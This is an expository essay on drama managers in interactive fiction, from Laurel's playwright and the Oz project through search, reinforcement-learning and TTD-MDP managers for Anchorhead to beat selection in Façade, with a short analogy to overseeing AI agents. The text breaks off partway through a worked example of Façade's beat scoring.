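# Drama management in interactive fiction and what it teaches about steering autonomous agents

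## What a drama manager is and why interactive stories needed one

A drama manager is a program that monitors an interactive story during play and changes the world or the characters to preserve the qualities the author wants. The idea dates from the 1980s, when a few researchers in theatre and artificial intelligence began to ask how a computer could let a person act freely inside a story and still make the story worthwhile. Drama managers belong to interactive fiction, in which a player acts within the story by typing commands, picking from menus or walking through a simulated world. The characters are the other figures in the story, which software controls. The author is whoever devised the story and specified how it should go.

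Suppose the player is a detective investigating a murder at a country house. The gardener saw someone burn a letter that night, and the author's plan depends on the detective asking him about it. If she instead spends an hour in the village, where the author put nothing to find, the story stalls. If she shoots the gardener, she loses the only route to the solution, and the surviving characters have no lines for what just happened. *Interactive Narrative* (Riedl and Bulitko, 2013) describes the same problem with Hamlet: if a player in the title role kills Claudius in the first act instead of the third, Shakespeare's text doesn't cover what comes next.

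One remedy is to write a branch for everything the player might do. *Choose Your Own Adventure* books work this way, with each choice at the foot of a page leading to a different page. The author keeps complete control of every path, but the amount of writing grows exponentially. *Game AI as Storytelling*, by Riedl, Thue and Bulitko, points out that the content at least doubles at every branching point. Three choices at each of ten points give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, paths. If branches never rejoin, the author has to write 3 + 9 + 27 + … + 59,049 = 88,572 scenes after the opening, and a player sees only ten of them in one playthrough. Authors can merge branches so that several choices lead to the same scene, but each merge reduces the difference those choices make.

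That arithmetic also assumes that the author lists the options. A player who can roam will meet events in her own order. *An Oz-Centric Review of Interactive Drama and Believable Agents* (Mateas, 1999) estimates that a 90-minute film has 12 to 15 plot points, the events important enough for a manager to track. Twelve events can occur in 479,001,600 different orders. Most of those orders make no sense as stories, as Mateas says, so something has to steer play towards the few that do. The earliest systems relied on local triggers, rules that set what a character or object does when a particular thing happens nearby. *A Survey and Qualitative Analysis of Recent Advances in Drama Management* (Roberts and Isbell, 2008) concludes that exhaustive sets of such triggers do not scale, which is why the job passed to a central program that tracks the whole story.

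### Laurel's playwright and the Oz project

Brenda Laurel worked out the idea in the early 1980s in Alan Kay's research laboratory at Atari. Her first plan needed no artificial intelligence. Aaron Reed, in a chapter of his history of text games called *1994: The Playground*, describes a room of wraparound screens where a hidden human "Playwright" would change the projected images and send in live actors as the player acted. Ray Bradbury had agreed to be the first Playwright. Atari disbanded the laboratory by early 1984, before anyone could build the room, and Laurel turned the idea into a doctoral dissertation, finished in 1986. The dissertation replaced the human playwright with an expert system, a program that applies a specialist's knowledge. In this design, as *EP 8.4* (Wardrip-Fruin, 2008) describes it, the player plays a character in the story while the playwright program controls the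 other characters and the model of the world.

Joseph Bates took this up at Carnegie Mellon University, where he had founded the Oz project in the late 1980s with Laurel as an adviser on dramatic theory. He explained why interactive stories need a manager in his notes for a July 1990 workshop, which the artist Abbe Don reprinted that December in *Interactive Fiction Part 2*. The feelings that come with a good story arise partly from its plot structure of complication, climax and resolution. A writer can build that structure into a fixed text but not into an interactive story, because nobody knows in advance which events the player will go through. The system must therefore subtly adjust the world and the characters during play.

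Bates saw two ways to build a drama manager. In the simpler one, the author draws a plot graph, a diagram showing which significant events must come before which, and the system runs it like a loosely ordered program. The author makes nearly all the dramatic judgements. In the more ambitious one, the system searches possible continuations for those with good dramatic shape, using a formula that scores whole stories. Bates called this a long-term research goal. In 1992 Bates argued to virtual reality researchers that they had concentrated on the interface and would need theories of character, presentation and drama if the medium was to match the novel or the cinema. A year later, in *Artificial Intelligence and Interactive Art*, Bates (1993) described such a system as the "artist's emissary during interaction".

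Later writers disagree mildly about who originated the drama manager. Roberts and Isbell name Laurel, while Riedl and Bulitko name Bates and his 1992 paper. *Game AI as Storytelling* sensibly credits Laurel with proposing the concept and Bates's group with being the first to investigate it.

### The bus station

Before building much software, the Oz group tried the idea on people. By Reed's account, one day in spring 1990 they put a volunteer on the stage of a small studio theatre with a troupe of improvising actors. Margaret Kelso of the university's drama department, Peter Weyhrauch and Bates published the work in 1993 as "Dramatic Presence". Mateas (2004), in *Façade and The Bus Station*, calls it a sanity check on whether a player would find it engaging to be among independent characters directed from above by a manager.

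Wardrip-Fruin gives the fullest description. Boxes, chairs and a table represented a bus station. Three actors wearing wireless headphones played an unhelpful clerk, a nearly blind passenger and a young man the group called the punk. An off-stage director followed a plot graph and gave them instructions through the headphones. The volunteer knew only that she had to buy a bus ticket to get to a relative's funeral. The clerk delayed her and the passenger asked her for help, while the young man went from begging to robbery at knifepoint. He cut the clerk's telephone line, and the clerk offered the volunteer a gun. In the best-known run, the volunteer fired into the air from behind the young man, and the actor playing him fell to the ground without waiting for a cue.

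The volunteers found it gripping. One said it went "from normal, to annoying, to out of control in a matter of seconds". Observers found it slow, and some grew bored enough to lose track of events. Mateas reports that the director sometimes told actors to reverse what they were doing. Riedl, in *A Comparison of Interactive Narrative System Approaches Using Human Improvisational Actors* (2010), adds that the director sometimes had to be rather heavy-handed, and that the volunteers noticed no inconsistency in the characters even where observers were acutely aware of it.

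Bates and his colleagues took this as support for their design and as a sign that participants and audiences are suited to different pacing. The experiment is well known, but its evidence is thin, and Riedl calls it anecdotal. It shows that a player can enjoy this kind of guidance, but it doesn't show whether a program could provide it, because a human director and trained actors supplied all the judgement. The onlookers may also have been bored for a reason specific to this experiment. Mateas later saw people watching *Façade*, an interactive drama he was building with Andrew Stern, who seemed almost as engaged as the person playing. Stern guessed that the bus station director had slowed the action to give the volunteer time to think.

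### The narrative paradox

The experiment was partly meant to test whether a player could be guided without feeling manipulated. In a passage that *Choice and Shape or the Shape of Choice* (2014) reproduces from the 1993 paper, Kelso, Weyhrauch and Bates describe two extremes. At one, the player enters a world, talks to whoever is there, plays with the objects and leaves when ready. At the other, the story pushes the player along a tight plot with few choices. They wanted something between the two that gave the player as much freedom as possible while still shaping the experience.

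Researchers call this problem the narrative paradox. The player's agency, the power to take meaningful actions and see their effect, conflicts with the author's wish for a well-formed story. As Mateas puts it, "Story is predestination; interaction is freedom". A dramatic arc needs tension that builds to a crisis and then resolves, and a player free to do anything at any time may resolve that tension early or never create it. According to Riedl and Bulitko, players usually break the story by accident, because they cannot see where it might go. Other players want a different story, and some are testing what the system will allow. The drama manager receives much the same action in all three cases, though the right response may differ.

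Laurel and the Oz group held that the author of an interactive story sets what makes it good, while the particular events vary with the player. They disagreed both with critics who concluded that interactive stories are impossible and with others who loosened the definition until anything that emerges from play counts as a story.

### From central control to characters left alone

Systems differ in how much the manager decides. At the extreme researchers call strong story, characters act only with the manager's guidance and permission. At the other extreme, strong autonomy, each character pursues its own goals with no information about the plot, and the resulting story is called an emergent narrative. In Roberts and Isbell's account, a manager that controls everything and blocks every player action produces an ordinary play, while a world with no manager leaves the player entirely free. Most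 systems lie between these extremes.

Central control gives a drama manager the most influence over the plot, but characters can seem forced when they act because the plot requires it. Full central control is also impractical, since a program cannot plan every gesture and line of dialogue. Drama managers therefore tend to work with larger units of plot and leave the details to other processes.

Autonomous characters create problems of their own, and the Oz group ran into them early. The group put most of its building effort into characters, including animated creatures named Woggles. Phoebe Sengers, a doctoral student on the project, enjoyed watching each of their behaviours on its own but found the combination a nightmare. The creatures jumped from one activity to the next before an audience could tell what they were doing. In Wardrip-Fruin's account of her diagnosis, the software chose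 whatever action was right for the character at that moment, whereas an actor chooses actions that communicate something to the audience.

Riedl compared the two approaches, again with humans in place of software. Professional actors improvised a murder mystery in which one actor, the detective, did not know the facts. In six trials the cast improvised unaided. In three others, a director stopped the scene whenever five minutes had passed without a new fact coming out and whispered the next fact from a prepared chart to a suspect, who had to work it into the performance. Viewers then watched films of the scenes. The results suggest that the two approaches would be nearly indistinguishable in believability and coherence if the systems were ideal, and that a manager may have an advantage when the story must contain particular features. Nine trials are too few to settle much, and practice also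 confounded the comparison. Unaided detectives always failed on their first attempt and always succeeded on their second, even though the experimenters had told the troupes that there would be a new culprit.

An interactive story can be enjoyable without a guiding plot. *Dramatic Presence in Improvised Stories* (2009) describes a University of Twente experiment in which improvising actors brought untrained people into a story that had none. The participants enjoyed it partly because they were helping to make up the story. The case for a drama manager is therefore strongest when an author wants something specific to happen.

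### The loop

Every drama manager on that scale repeats four steps: it observes what has happened, predicts what may follow, chooses an intervention and carries it out. According to Roberts and Isbell, this requires a set of plot points for tracking progress and a set of actions the manager can take, such as hinting at an event, causing it or blocking it. The manager also needs a player model, which predicts how the player will respond to each action, and a statement of the author's intent. That statement may be a plot, a set of constraints or example stories. In many systems it is an evaluation function, a formula that scores a whole experience so that the manager can compare possible futures.

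An example with invented numbers shows how these parts work together. The country-house mystery's author gives a score of 0.9 to stories in which the detective hears the gardener's evidence before she accuses anyone, and 0.3 to the rest. The player model estimates a 0.25 chance that she will seek him out unprompted. If the manager does nothing, the expected score is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.45. If the cook mentions that the gardener was up late that night, and this raises the chance to 0.6, the expected score becomes 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66. The manager could also have the gardener burst in and confess what he saw. The detective would then be certain to hear the evidence, but if the author has set a penalty of 0.3 for such an obvious push, the score is only 0.6. The manager therefore chooses the cook's remark, which has the highest expected score.

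Roberts and Isbell describe the same trade-off in general terms, saying that gentle guidance may fail and that heavy-handed guidance works but is noticeable. In their example, the author wants the player to enter a building. Herding the player through the door would be obvious, so the manager might arrange for a noise inside.

Real drama managers differ most in the prediction step. The one the Oz group designed waits until the player's actions amount to a new plot point, then plays out the possible remaining moves, alternating between its own and the player's, much as a chess program does. A system that only runs a plot graph checks which events have happened and then offers hints or puts up obstacles. As Mateas observes, it cannot examine what might happen later.

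The same loop works outside drama. Riedl and Bulitko use the term "experience manager" for a program that guides any interactive experience, including a lesson or a training exercise, where the aim may be to give a student problems in a useful order.

Overseeing an AI agent involves some of the same work. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by acting in software or in the world, and its overseer is the person or system responsible for watching and correcting it. Somebody has to state the aim beforehand, and the overseer then has to decide from partial evidence when and how strongly to intervene. Riedl and Bulitko describe the experience manager as an autonomous surrogate for an author who cannot be present during play. Researchers have been building such surrogates, and recording how they failed, since the early 1990s. Most of that record comes from small stories,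 simulated players and small user studies, and it concerns people who came to be entertained or taught. But it includes worked attempts to state an aim precisely enough for a program to act on, with reports of what the program then did.

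## Searching for the best intervention: Tea for Three and Anchorhead

Peter Weyhrauch's 1997 doctoral dissertation at Carnegie Mellon implemented Bates's proposal for a manager that searches possible continuations and scores whole stories. Weyhrauch, who had helped run the bus station experiment, tested the method on *Tea for Three*, a simplified version of Infocom's text game *Deadline*, and reported excellent results. Few researchers followed this up until *Search-Based Drama Management in the Interactive Fiction Anchorhead* (Nelson and Mateas, 2005) applied the method to a larger story. The method did much worse there, and Nelson, Mateas and several colleagues spent the next three years working out why.

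The method depends on two assumptions: that a formula can express what an author wants, and that a search can steer play towards high scores on that formula. Almost all the early experiments tested the second assumption without testing the first, which is what the later arguments were mostly about.

### Plot points and manager actions

*Anchorhead* is a text game by Michael S. Gentry in the style of H. P. Lovecraft. The player controls a woman whose husband has inherited a mansion in an unfriendly town, and she looks into the history of the family that owned it. The full game has well over a hundred significant plot points. Nelson and Mateas adapted its second day to stand alone, with 29 plot points and two subplots that each lead to an ending. In one subplot, she finds a safe behind a bookcase and takes a puzzle box from it. A shopkeeper opens the box for her, and she fits the lens it contains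 to a telescope and sees an evil god approaching on a comet. In the other, she bribes a vagrant with liquor, questions him about a child named William who supposedly died, and eventually gets a book hidden in the sewers.

The manager works on an abstract copy of this story and doesn't receive the player's individual commands. When the player finds the safe, the game sends the manager a message that this plot point has occurred. The manager may reply with an action, which the game carries out.

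Ordering constraints record what the game's mechanics allow. The player can open the safe only after she has found it and learned the combination. She can ask the vagrant about William only after learning that he existed, which she can do through any one of three plot points. Weyhrauch's constraints could only require that all of several earlier events had happened, so Nelson and Mateas added constraints that require any one of them. The constraints still allow orders that are possible but make a poor story, and the scoring formula has to deal with those.

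The author also decides how finely to divide the story. A conversation could be a single plot point, or each topic or line in it could be a separate one. The manager can't act on anything the author leaves out, but every added plot point slows the search and makes important events harder to pick out from trivial ones. Nelson and Mateas suggest including an event if the manager might want to change it or if it strongly affects the quality of the story. Uneven detail also distorts the result, because the method treats all plot points as equally important and equally likely. If the author splits one conversation into ten plot points and leaves another whole, the first counts ten times as much as the second.

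The manager can drop a hint, for instance by having the vagrant mention that the key to the crypt is in the basement. It can also use a causer to make a plot point happen, such as the vagrant talking about his past unprompted. A temporary denier makes a plot point impossible until the manager uses a matching re-enabler, so the shopkeeper might refuse to part with an amulet now and offer it later. A permanent denier rules out a plot point for the rest of the game. For example, if the player hasn't yet found the safe, the game can turn the bookcase that hides it into an ordinary one. The manager can also end the game.

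*Tea for Three* was small enough that Weyhrauch could assume any action was available at any time. *Anchorhead* covers a whole town, and it makes no sense for the vagrant to bring up a topic when the player isn't near him. Nelson and Mateas therefore allowed some actions only right after a particular plot point, or right after any plot point in a particular place.

Permanent deniers are the riskiest. Suppose one gives the best outcome in 90% of the ways the player might continue. If she takes the story into the other 10%, the manager can't reverse the denier and may have no good way to finish. Changing the bookcase removes the safe, and with it the puzzle box, the lens and the comet ending. If she then loses interest in the vagrant, the manager has already removed the alternative. Nelson and Mateas prefer temporary deniers because the manager can reverse them when its forecast is wrong. They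 still keep some permanent ones, because the game cannot always restore a missing thing without an absurd coincidence.

### What the formula rewards

The evaluation function here is a sum of features, each between 0 and 1, multiplied by weights that the author chooses:

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₇f₇

Three of the seven *Anchorhead* features concern coherence. Location flow is high when successive plot points happen in the same place. Thought flow is high when they concern the same subject, as when a player finds the safe and then looks for its combination before something else distracts her. Motivation is high when earlier events have given the player a reason to care about later ones. For example, finding the lens in the puzzle box is motivated if she has already found the observatory and noticed that the telescope lacks a lens.

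Two more features concern the two subplots. Plot mixing rewards an opening that draws on both, and plot homing rewards a later part that sticks to one. Together they favour a player who explores both subplots at first and then commits to one.

The last two features evaluate the manager's behaviour. "Manipulativity" penalises interventions that the player is likely to notice, using a score the author assigns to each action. "Choices" measures how many plot points could have come next at each stage, given the ordering constraints and whatever the manager has caused or denied. Nelson and Mateas included it because a manager with plenty of deniers would otherwise block everything except the single best story.

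Weyhrauch had measured freedom differently, with an "options" feature that listed twelve goals a player might have in *Tea for Three*, such as talking to George about the new will. That goal is open from when she finds a note about the will until she has the conversation or loses the chance. A story scores higher on this feature when many goals are open early on and fewer are open towards the end. The feature comes closer to what people mean by agency, but an author has to write the list by hand for each story, whereas a program can compute "choices" for any story.

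### Expectimax

A chess program looks ahead by assuming that its opponent will make the most damaging reply. A player in a story isn't trying to lower the author's score, so the drama manager averages over the things she might do. Programmers call this expectimax search, because it alternates between taking an expected value and taking a maximum. If h is the story so far, including the manager's own actions, its value is

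V(h) = maxₐ Σₑ P(e | h, a) · V(h, a, e)

Here a is any action available to the manager, including doing nothing, and e is any plot point that could come next. P(e | h, a) is the player model's probability that e follows, and V(h, a, e) is the value of the story once a and e are added to it. When the story is complete, V is the author's score.

In Weyhrauch's player model, which the later studies kept, every possible next plot point is equally likely unless the manager has hinted at one. A hint multiplies the weight of its target by m, so if n plot points are possible, the hinted one has a probability of m / (m + n − 1).

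In this invented example, three plot points are equally likely to come next, and the stories that follow them score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 on the rest of the formula. If the manager does nothing, the expected value is (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.60. A hint that makes the best plot point four times as likely as each of the others raises it to (4 × 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.4) / 6 = 0.75. Causing that plot point gives 0.9. Doing nothing and hinting each score 1 on "choices" because all three plot points remain possible, while causing one scores 1/3 because only one of the three remains. The example ignores manipulativity to keep the arithmetic short.

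| Manager action | Expected story value | "Choices" | Score with "choices" at 15% | Score with "choices" at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.60 | 1 | 0.660 | 0.800 |
| Hint at the best event | 0.75 | 1 | 0.788 | 0.875 |
| Cause the best event | 0.90 | 1/3 | 0.815 | 0.617 |

The manager forces the event when "choices" carries 15% of the weight, but at 50% it drops a hint and leaves the rest to the player. The two actions score equally at about 18%, so an author who sets the weight slightly too low gets a coercive manager, and nothing in the formula reveals the mistake.

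In a real search, each of the three story values would come from the same calculation one event further on, and so on to the end of the story. With ten manager actions and five possible events at every stage, there are 50 combinations for one step and 6.25 million for four. Weyhrauch searched *Tea for Three* in full by using symmetries to reduce the search to a table of about 2.7 million entries. But the table depended on the particular features in the formula, and changing them would have meant reprogramming it. Nelson and Mateas estimated that such a table for one day of *Anchorhead* would need at least hundreds of millions of entries.

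Weyhrauch's practical alternative was a sampling search called SAS+. It examines every combination up to a cutoff, then generates a fixed number of random endings from each position it has reached and averages their scores. The manager takes no further action in these endings. Any plot point it has temporarily denied becomes possible again, because otherwise some samples could not reach an ending.

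### From the 97th percentile to the 64th

The raw scores mean little on their own, so these studies report percentiles. A simulated player produces many stories without a manager, and the researchers calculate where the average managed story would rank among them. Nelson and Mateas report that on *Tea for Three*, the full search put the average managed story at the 99th percentile. SAS+ looked only one step ahead before it began sampling and still reached the 97th, so it did almost as well as the full search on that story.

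For *Anchorhead*, Nelson and Mateas generated 10,000 unmanaged stories and 100 managed ones, allowing SAS+ two seconds per decision. The average managed story ranked at the 64th percentile, whether the simulated player ignored hints or responded to them as the model predicted. The manager improved the stories, but far less than in *Tea for Three*.

One possible explanation was that the *Anchorhead* manager had too few useful actions. Nelson and Mateas tested this by giving the manager a "synthetic" set of actions, with a causer, a temporary denier and a re-enabler for every plot point. Many of these actions could never have been carried out plausibly in the real game. The manager's stories scored worse than stories with no manager at all, even though such complete control should have let it do very well.

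A full search could not have produced that result, because doing nothing was always an option. Nelson and Mateas blame the short horizon. SAS+ picks whatever raises the average score, assuming the manager will never act again. This suits a causer but not a pair of actions that only work together. Suppose the player should find the observatory before the shopkeeper opens the puzzle box. The manager needs to deny the opening, wait until the player has seen the telescope, and then allow it. If the observatory lies beyond the cutoff, the random endings permit the opening again straight away, so the search can't measure what waiting would achieve. The synthetic set made this worse by adding dozens of actions to consider in the same two seconds.

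A short horizon alone should make a manager miss opportunities but not make stories worse. Because the managed stories scored below the unmanaged ones, the manager's estimates must also have been wrong, and the treatment of denied events is a plausible source of error. The random endings are generated as if a denied event will become available again without the manager using a turn. In play, the event stays unavailable until the manager uses a turn to release it, and a manager that plans one step at a time may not do so when it should.

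### Learning in advance

*Reinforcement Learning for Declarative Optimization-Based Drama Management* (Nelson, Roberts and colleagues, 2006) moved the heavy computation to before the game starts. It used temporal-difference learning, a method that had already produced an expert backgammon program. The computer simulates many thousands of games and estimates the value of each partial story, adjusting each estimate towards its estimate for the story one event later. Only finished stories have true scores, but over many games those scores affect the estimates for earlier and earlier points, back to the openings. There are too many partial stories to list, so a neural network learns to estimate their values. During play, the manager picks the action that leads to the highest estimate.

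Nelson and colleagues also changed the simulated player used in training. Normally one would train the manager with the kind of player it will meet in the test, here a random explorer. They instead used a player who chose where to go from the manager's own estimates, sometimes heading for states with low estimates and sometimes for states with high ones. The resulting policies did better even with the random explorer. The team thinks a partly hostile player forces the manager to learn to avoid positions from which a story is easily spoiled. Training with a purely cooperative player gave the worst results, and training with a purely hostile one also gave poor results in the test with the synthetic actions.

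They compared the methods on *Tea for Three* and on a single *Anchorhead* subplot. The figures are the percentile of the average managed story.

| Method | *Tea for Three* | One *Anchorhead* subplot |
|---|---|---|
| SAS+ search | 96.3 | 42.5 |
| Learning, ordinary training | 81.2 | 80.4 |
| Learning, modified training | 91.3 | 82.8 |

Search still did better than the learned policies on *Tea for Three*, the easier story. The *Anchorhead* subplot is harder because its unmanaged stories fall into three separate clusters of quality, which suggests that a few decisions determine the outcome. SAS+ search left all three clusters in place. Ordinary learning almost eliminated the worst one, and the modified training produced a single cluster with higher scores. The search diverged from the learned policies very early, after an average of 1.4 plot points, so it was probably missing decisions whose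 effects appeared only much later.

None of the methods did well on the larger version with both subplots and the game's realistic actions. When Nelson and colleagues supplied a synthetic set of actions, the learned policy did very well and SAS+ still did badly. They took this as some evidence that the realistic actions had been too weak, a problem the author has to fix because a better algorithm can't.

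The synthetic set produced high scores, but the researchers found that the stories behind them were nearly all identical. The manager was bringing about the same very small range of good stories every time.

### Aiming at a spread of stories

Roberts, Nelson and colleagues (2006) argued in *Targeting Specific Distributions of Trajectories in MDPs* that maximising a score was the wrong objective for a drama manager. Under that objective, stories vary only because players are unpredictable, and a powerful enough manager can cancel out that variation. A manager that led every player to the same highly rated story would count as a complete success. They proposed that the story's author specify how often each story should happen, and that the manager choose its actions at random, with probabilities that produce that mixture.

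A targeted trajectory distribution Markov decision process, or TTD-MDP, adapts the Markov decision process, a standard model of choice over time made up of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and a reward to maximise. In a TTD-MDP, the state is the whole history so far, and a target probability for each complete story replaces the reward. The solution is a policy π(a | t), which gives the probability of taking action a after the partial story t.

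Every partial story has exactly one history behind it, so all the stories together form a tree. The algorithm writes the target probabilities on the complete stories at the tips and works back towards the root. At each branching point it looks for action probabilities that satisfy one equation for each possible continuation t′:

P(t′ | t) = Σₐ P(t′ | t, a) · π(a | t)

The left side is how often the author wants that continuation, and the right side is how often the manager's mixture of actions would produce it, given the player model. The algorithm then sets the target for the branching point to the sum of the targets for its continuations and moves one step closer to the root.

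Sometimes no mixture of actions can produce the probabilities an author wants. In an example from Roberts and colleagues, the author wants continuations X, Y and Z to occur with probabilities 0, 1/3 and 2/3. Action A leads to X or Z with equal chance, B to X or Y, and C to Y or Z. Solving the equations gives probabilities of 1/3 for A, −1/3 for B and 1 for C. Because a probability can't be negative, the algorithm sets B to zero and rescales A and C to 1/4 and 3/4. X, Y and Z then occur with probabilities 0.125, 0.375 and 0.5. No mixture could meet the target for Z, because no action produces Z more than half the time.

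The full tree for *Anchorhead* is far too large to build, so the team built a smaller one from sampled stories. They set a target probability of zero for stories that scored below 0.55 and made the rest somewhat more likely the higher they scored. The player often strayed outside the sampled tree. If the manager then stopped acting, the number of low-rated stories rose, almost the opposite of what the team wanted. If it switched to SAS+, virtually no stories scored below 0.55 and the rest were well spread out. SAS+ on its own had increased the number of both very good and very bad stories. Roberts and colleagues suggest that it did better as a fallback because the tree had already brought the story to a promising point, with fewer possibilities left to search.

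Setting negative probabilities to zero is a patch, and it doesn't guarantee the closest possible match to the target. Bhat, Roberts and colleagues (2007), in *A Globally Optimal Algorithm for TTD-MDPs*, found a method that does. They measured the mismatch between the target distribution p and the achieved distribution q by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over complete stories τ:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(τ) log [p(τ) / q(τ)]

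The probability of a whole story is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so its logarithm is a sum, and the manager can solve each branching point separately and still get the best overall match. It can do this during play, solving only the points the player reaches, if it can quickly compute how much of the target lies down each branch. On *Anchorhead*, the new method gave almost the same results as the patched one, and the team had to construct special cases to show a clear difference.

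Someone still has to supply the target distribution. Roberts and colleagues derived theirs from the old evaluation function, so the author still needed a good formula. *Authorial Idioms for Target Distributions in TTD-MDPs* (Roberts, Bhat and colleagues, 2007) describes another method, in which the author provides a few prototype stories and the system builds a distribution around them.

### Fifteen interventions in sixteen events

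In 2008 Nelson and Mateas defended the original approach in *Another Look at Search-Based Drama Management*, although both had helped develop the alternative. They argued that variety is different from agency. A player has agency if acting differently gives her a meaningfully different story. If the manager picks a story at random and forces her through it, she has no more influence than if it forced the same story on everyone.

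Intervention counts from *Anchorhead* with the synthetic actions support this. The maximising manager and the TTD-MDP manager each intervened about 15 times on average, in an experience only 16 plot points long. TTD-MDP varied what it forced on the player from one run to the next, but it intervened almost as often as it could.

Nelson and Mateas blamed the evaluation function both systems used, in which "choices" made up 15% of the total weight. When they raised it to 50%, each manager's interventions fell to about 5 per experience.

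The author's wish for player freedom had always been in the formula, but its weight was too small to restrain a powerful manager. Because a coerced story could score very well, researchers discovered the problem only by examining what the managers were doing, which matters to anyone who writes objectives for AI agents. The problem was less obvious in the weaker managers of 2005 because they lacked the actions to force a story through.

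The 2008 study also found search more effective than it had appeared in 2005. TTD-MDP and expectimax are variants of one algorithm. Both explore a tree of possible stories and work back from the endings, but they calculate different things at each point. Nelson and Mateas assumed a minute would pass between plot points and let expectimax search progressively deeper in the background for that time, instead of for two seconds. With the synthetic actions, it produced almost the same range of scores as a TTD-MDP manager with a tree of 1.5 million stories. Search with these actions had done worse than no drama management in 2005, so the earlier failure seems to have come from searching too little.

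The reply is persuasive about agency but doesn't fully resolve the complaint about replaying. Bhat and colleagues had already pointed out that rewarding "choices" helps a returning player only if she plays differently. If she repeats herself, the game may respond the same way and feel predictable. Nelson and Mateas answer that players may enjoy working out how their actions change the story, and that a manager acting at random makes this harder. Who is right probably depends on the game. Nelson and Mateas do accept that a target distribution makes sense when the distribution itself is the goal, as with an automated museum guide that must keep visitors from crowding into one room.

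The drop from 15 interventions to 5 is also limited evidence. The player was simulated, and the synthetic set in that comparison contained no hints, which a real game would use often. Nelson and Mateas don't report how much the extra freedom reduced coherence. The "choices" measure counts how many events could come next, regardless of whether the player would care which one does, so three interchangeable errands score as highly as three serious decisions.

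### Real players

The player in all these experiments was a program that picked at random from the available plot points. It ignored distance, so an event across town was as likely as one in the next room. If a real person wandered for a long time without reaching a plot point, the manager's abstract copy of the story would not change, and the manager would do nothing to help. Nelson and Mateas acknowledge both faults and suggest treating a lull as an event.

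Some of the same researchers had begun to build playable games. *Authoring an Interactive Narrative with Declarative Optimization-Based Drama Management* (Nelson, Ashmore and Mateas, 2006) describes *The Guilty*, a game built with the engine of the role-playing game *Neverwinter Nights*. The researchers used the manager to create a changing plot that they had found difficult to produce by other means. Two years later, Sullivan, Chen and Mateas put an expectimax manager into *EMPath*, an adventure game set in a dungeon of 25 rooms (*Integrating Drama Management into an Adventure Game*). They found that none of the existing features covered pacing. A story could have its events in an excellent order and still leave the player walking through empty rooms between them. They added a feature that measured how closely plot points follow one another, and had the player model estimate how many rooms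 the player would cross between them. Their first tests with players were encouraging, but they described the results as preliminary.

Another group at Georgia Tech studied *Anchorhead* more fully. For *Drama Management and Player Modeling for Interactive Fiction Games*, Sharma, Ontañón and colleagues rebuilt part of the game with numbered menus and recruited 22 people, nine of whom had little or no experience of games. Everyone played twice, once with the manager and once without, and half played with the manager first. The two games together took about 45 minutes.

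This manager also used expectimax, looking five moves ahead with manager and player moves alternating, and it assumed that a hint doubled the chance of the action it suggested. Its formula had a new ingredient, a prediction of what the particular player would enjoy. After each game people rated the plot points they had met. For a new player, the manager found earlier players who had behaved similarly and averaged their ratings. It then scored a possible future as

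c × p + (1 − c) × a

where p is the predicted interest, a is the score from the author's rules on coherence and manipulation, and c is the manager's confidence in the prediction. When confidence was low, the author's rules dominated.

The inexperienced players benefited most. Several got lost without the manager, and one asked whether he could quit, though he eventually finished. Another had the manager only in his first game. He assumed its hints were an ordinary part of *Anchorhead* and realised how much they had helped him only when he played the second game without them. Experienced players were less pleased. One called the hints "too obvious" and another wanted subtler ones.

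Hints could also spoil a puzzle. One player enjoyed working out a puzzle and rated it highly, so the manager steered a similar player towards it and gave clues. The second player found it dull. The ratings showed that people liked the puzzle, but not that they had liked solving it without help. Sharma and colleagues concluded that players should rate the interventions as well as the events.

The predictions of players' interest were generally weak. Most measures of how people played had almost no correlation with what they enjoyed. The best predictor was the similarity of the interventions they had received, with a correlation of about 0.26. The evidence for the manager as a whole comes from interviews and observation, and it could be biased because one of the researchers watched each session and the team told players which game had been managed before asking for their opinions. Players were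 also more comfortable in their second game, whichever version it was, although reversing the order for half of them should have balanced this out.

Deniers affected two players very differently. One had reached an ending he disliked in his first, unmanaged game. In his second, the manager kept him away from that ending, and he preferred the one he found instead. The other player was also on his second game when the manager blocked an action that had led to an ending in his first. He noticed that the action was gone and felt manipulated. He told the researchers that he would have preferred a hint towards the other ending, and that he would play similar games again "if there are no deniers". The manager did not track how many times someone had played, so it could not account for what he remembered.

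## Façade: a manager that chooses scenes and characters that perform them

The *Anchorhead* managers chose which events should happen, and the game presented them. In *Façade*, a drama about a failing marriage, presenting the events was most of the work. Michael Mateas and Andrew Stern spent five years on the project and released it as a free download in July 2005. More than 150,000 people had downloaded it by the time they published *Writing Façade* (2008).

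The player is an old college friend of Grace and Trip, a well-off couple in their early thirties who have invited her round for drinks. She arrives to hear them arguing behind the door. For about 20 minutes, she can walk around their apartment, pick things up, hug or kiss either of them, and type anything she likes at any moment. They answer in recorded voices. At first they try to get her to take sides over the decorating, a holiday in Italy and what to drink. Then the bickering becomes a crisis, and they draw her into the deeper problems of their marriage. There are five endings. Grace or Trip may confess a secret and leave, both may be too afraid to do anything, or they may understand each other well enough to stay together. If the player behaves badly enough, they throw her out early.

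Façade keeps one number for whose side the player seems to be on, a set of counters for how much Grace and Trip have learned about themselves, and another number for the tension. The player never sees these scores and has to infer them from the performance. Mateas and Stern think the performance conveyed the side-taking score better than the counters.

### Choosing the next beat

In dramatic writing, a beat is the smallest unit of action, usually one action and the response to it. Mateas and Stern use the word for a larger unit, about a minute of drama on one topic, such as the argument over Italy, along with the couple's possible reactions if the player joins in. *Façade* has 27 beats, and a player sees about 15 of them in a session.

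Only one beat runs at a time. When it finishes or breaks off, the drama manager chooses another. Each beat carries preconditions, which state when it makes sense, and effects, which state how it changes the story, including the tension. Mateas and Stern, in *Integrating Plot, Character and Natural Language Processing in the Interactive Drama Façade*, set out the procedure. The manager first discards beats it has already used and beats whose preconditions don't hold. If the author has given some of the rest a higher priority, it keeps only those. It then scores each beat by how closely it would follow a tension curve drawn by the author, which rises to a climax and then falls:

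slope = (T_target − T_now) / n

score = 1 / e^|slope − ΔT|

Here n is the number of beats left in the current stretch of the curve, and ΔT is the change in tension that the beat would cause. Finally, the manager multiplies each score by a weight the author has set and draws a beat at random, with higher-scoring beats more likely to be drawn.

In this invented example, the tension is 1 and should reach 4 within three beats, so the ideal next beat raises it by 1. The last column shows what happens if the author doubles the weight of the Italy beat for players who have already mentioned Italy.

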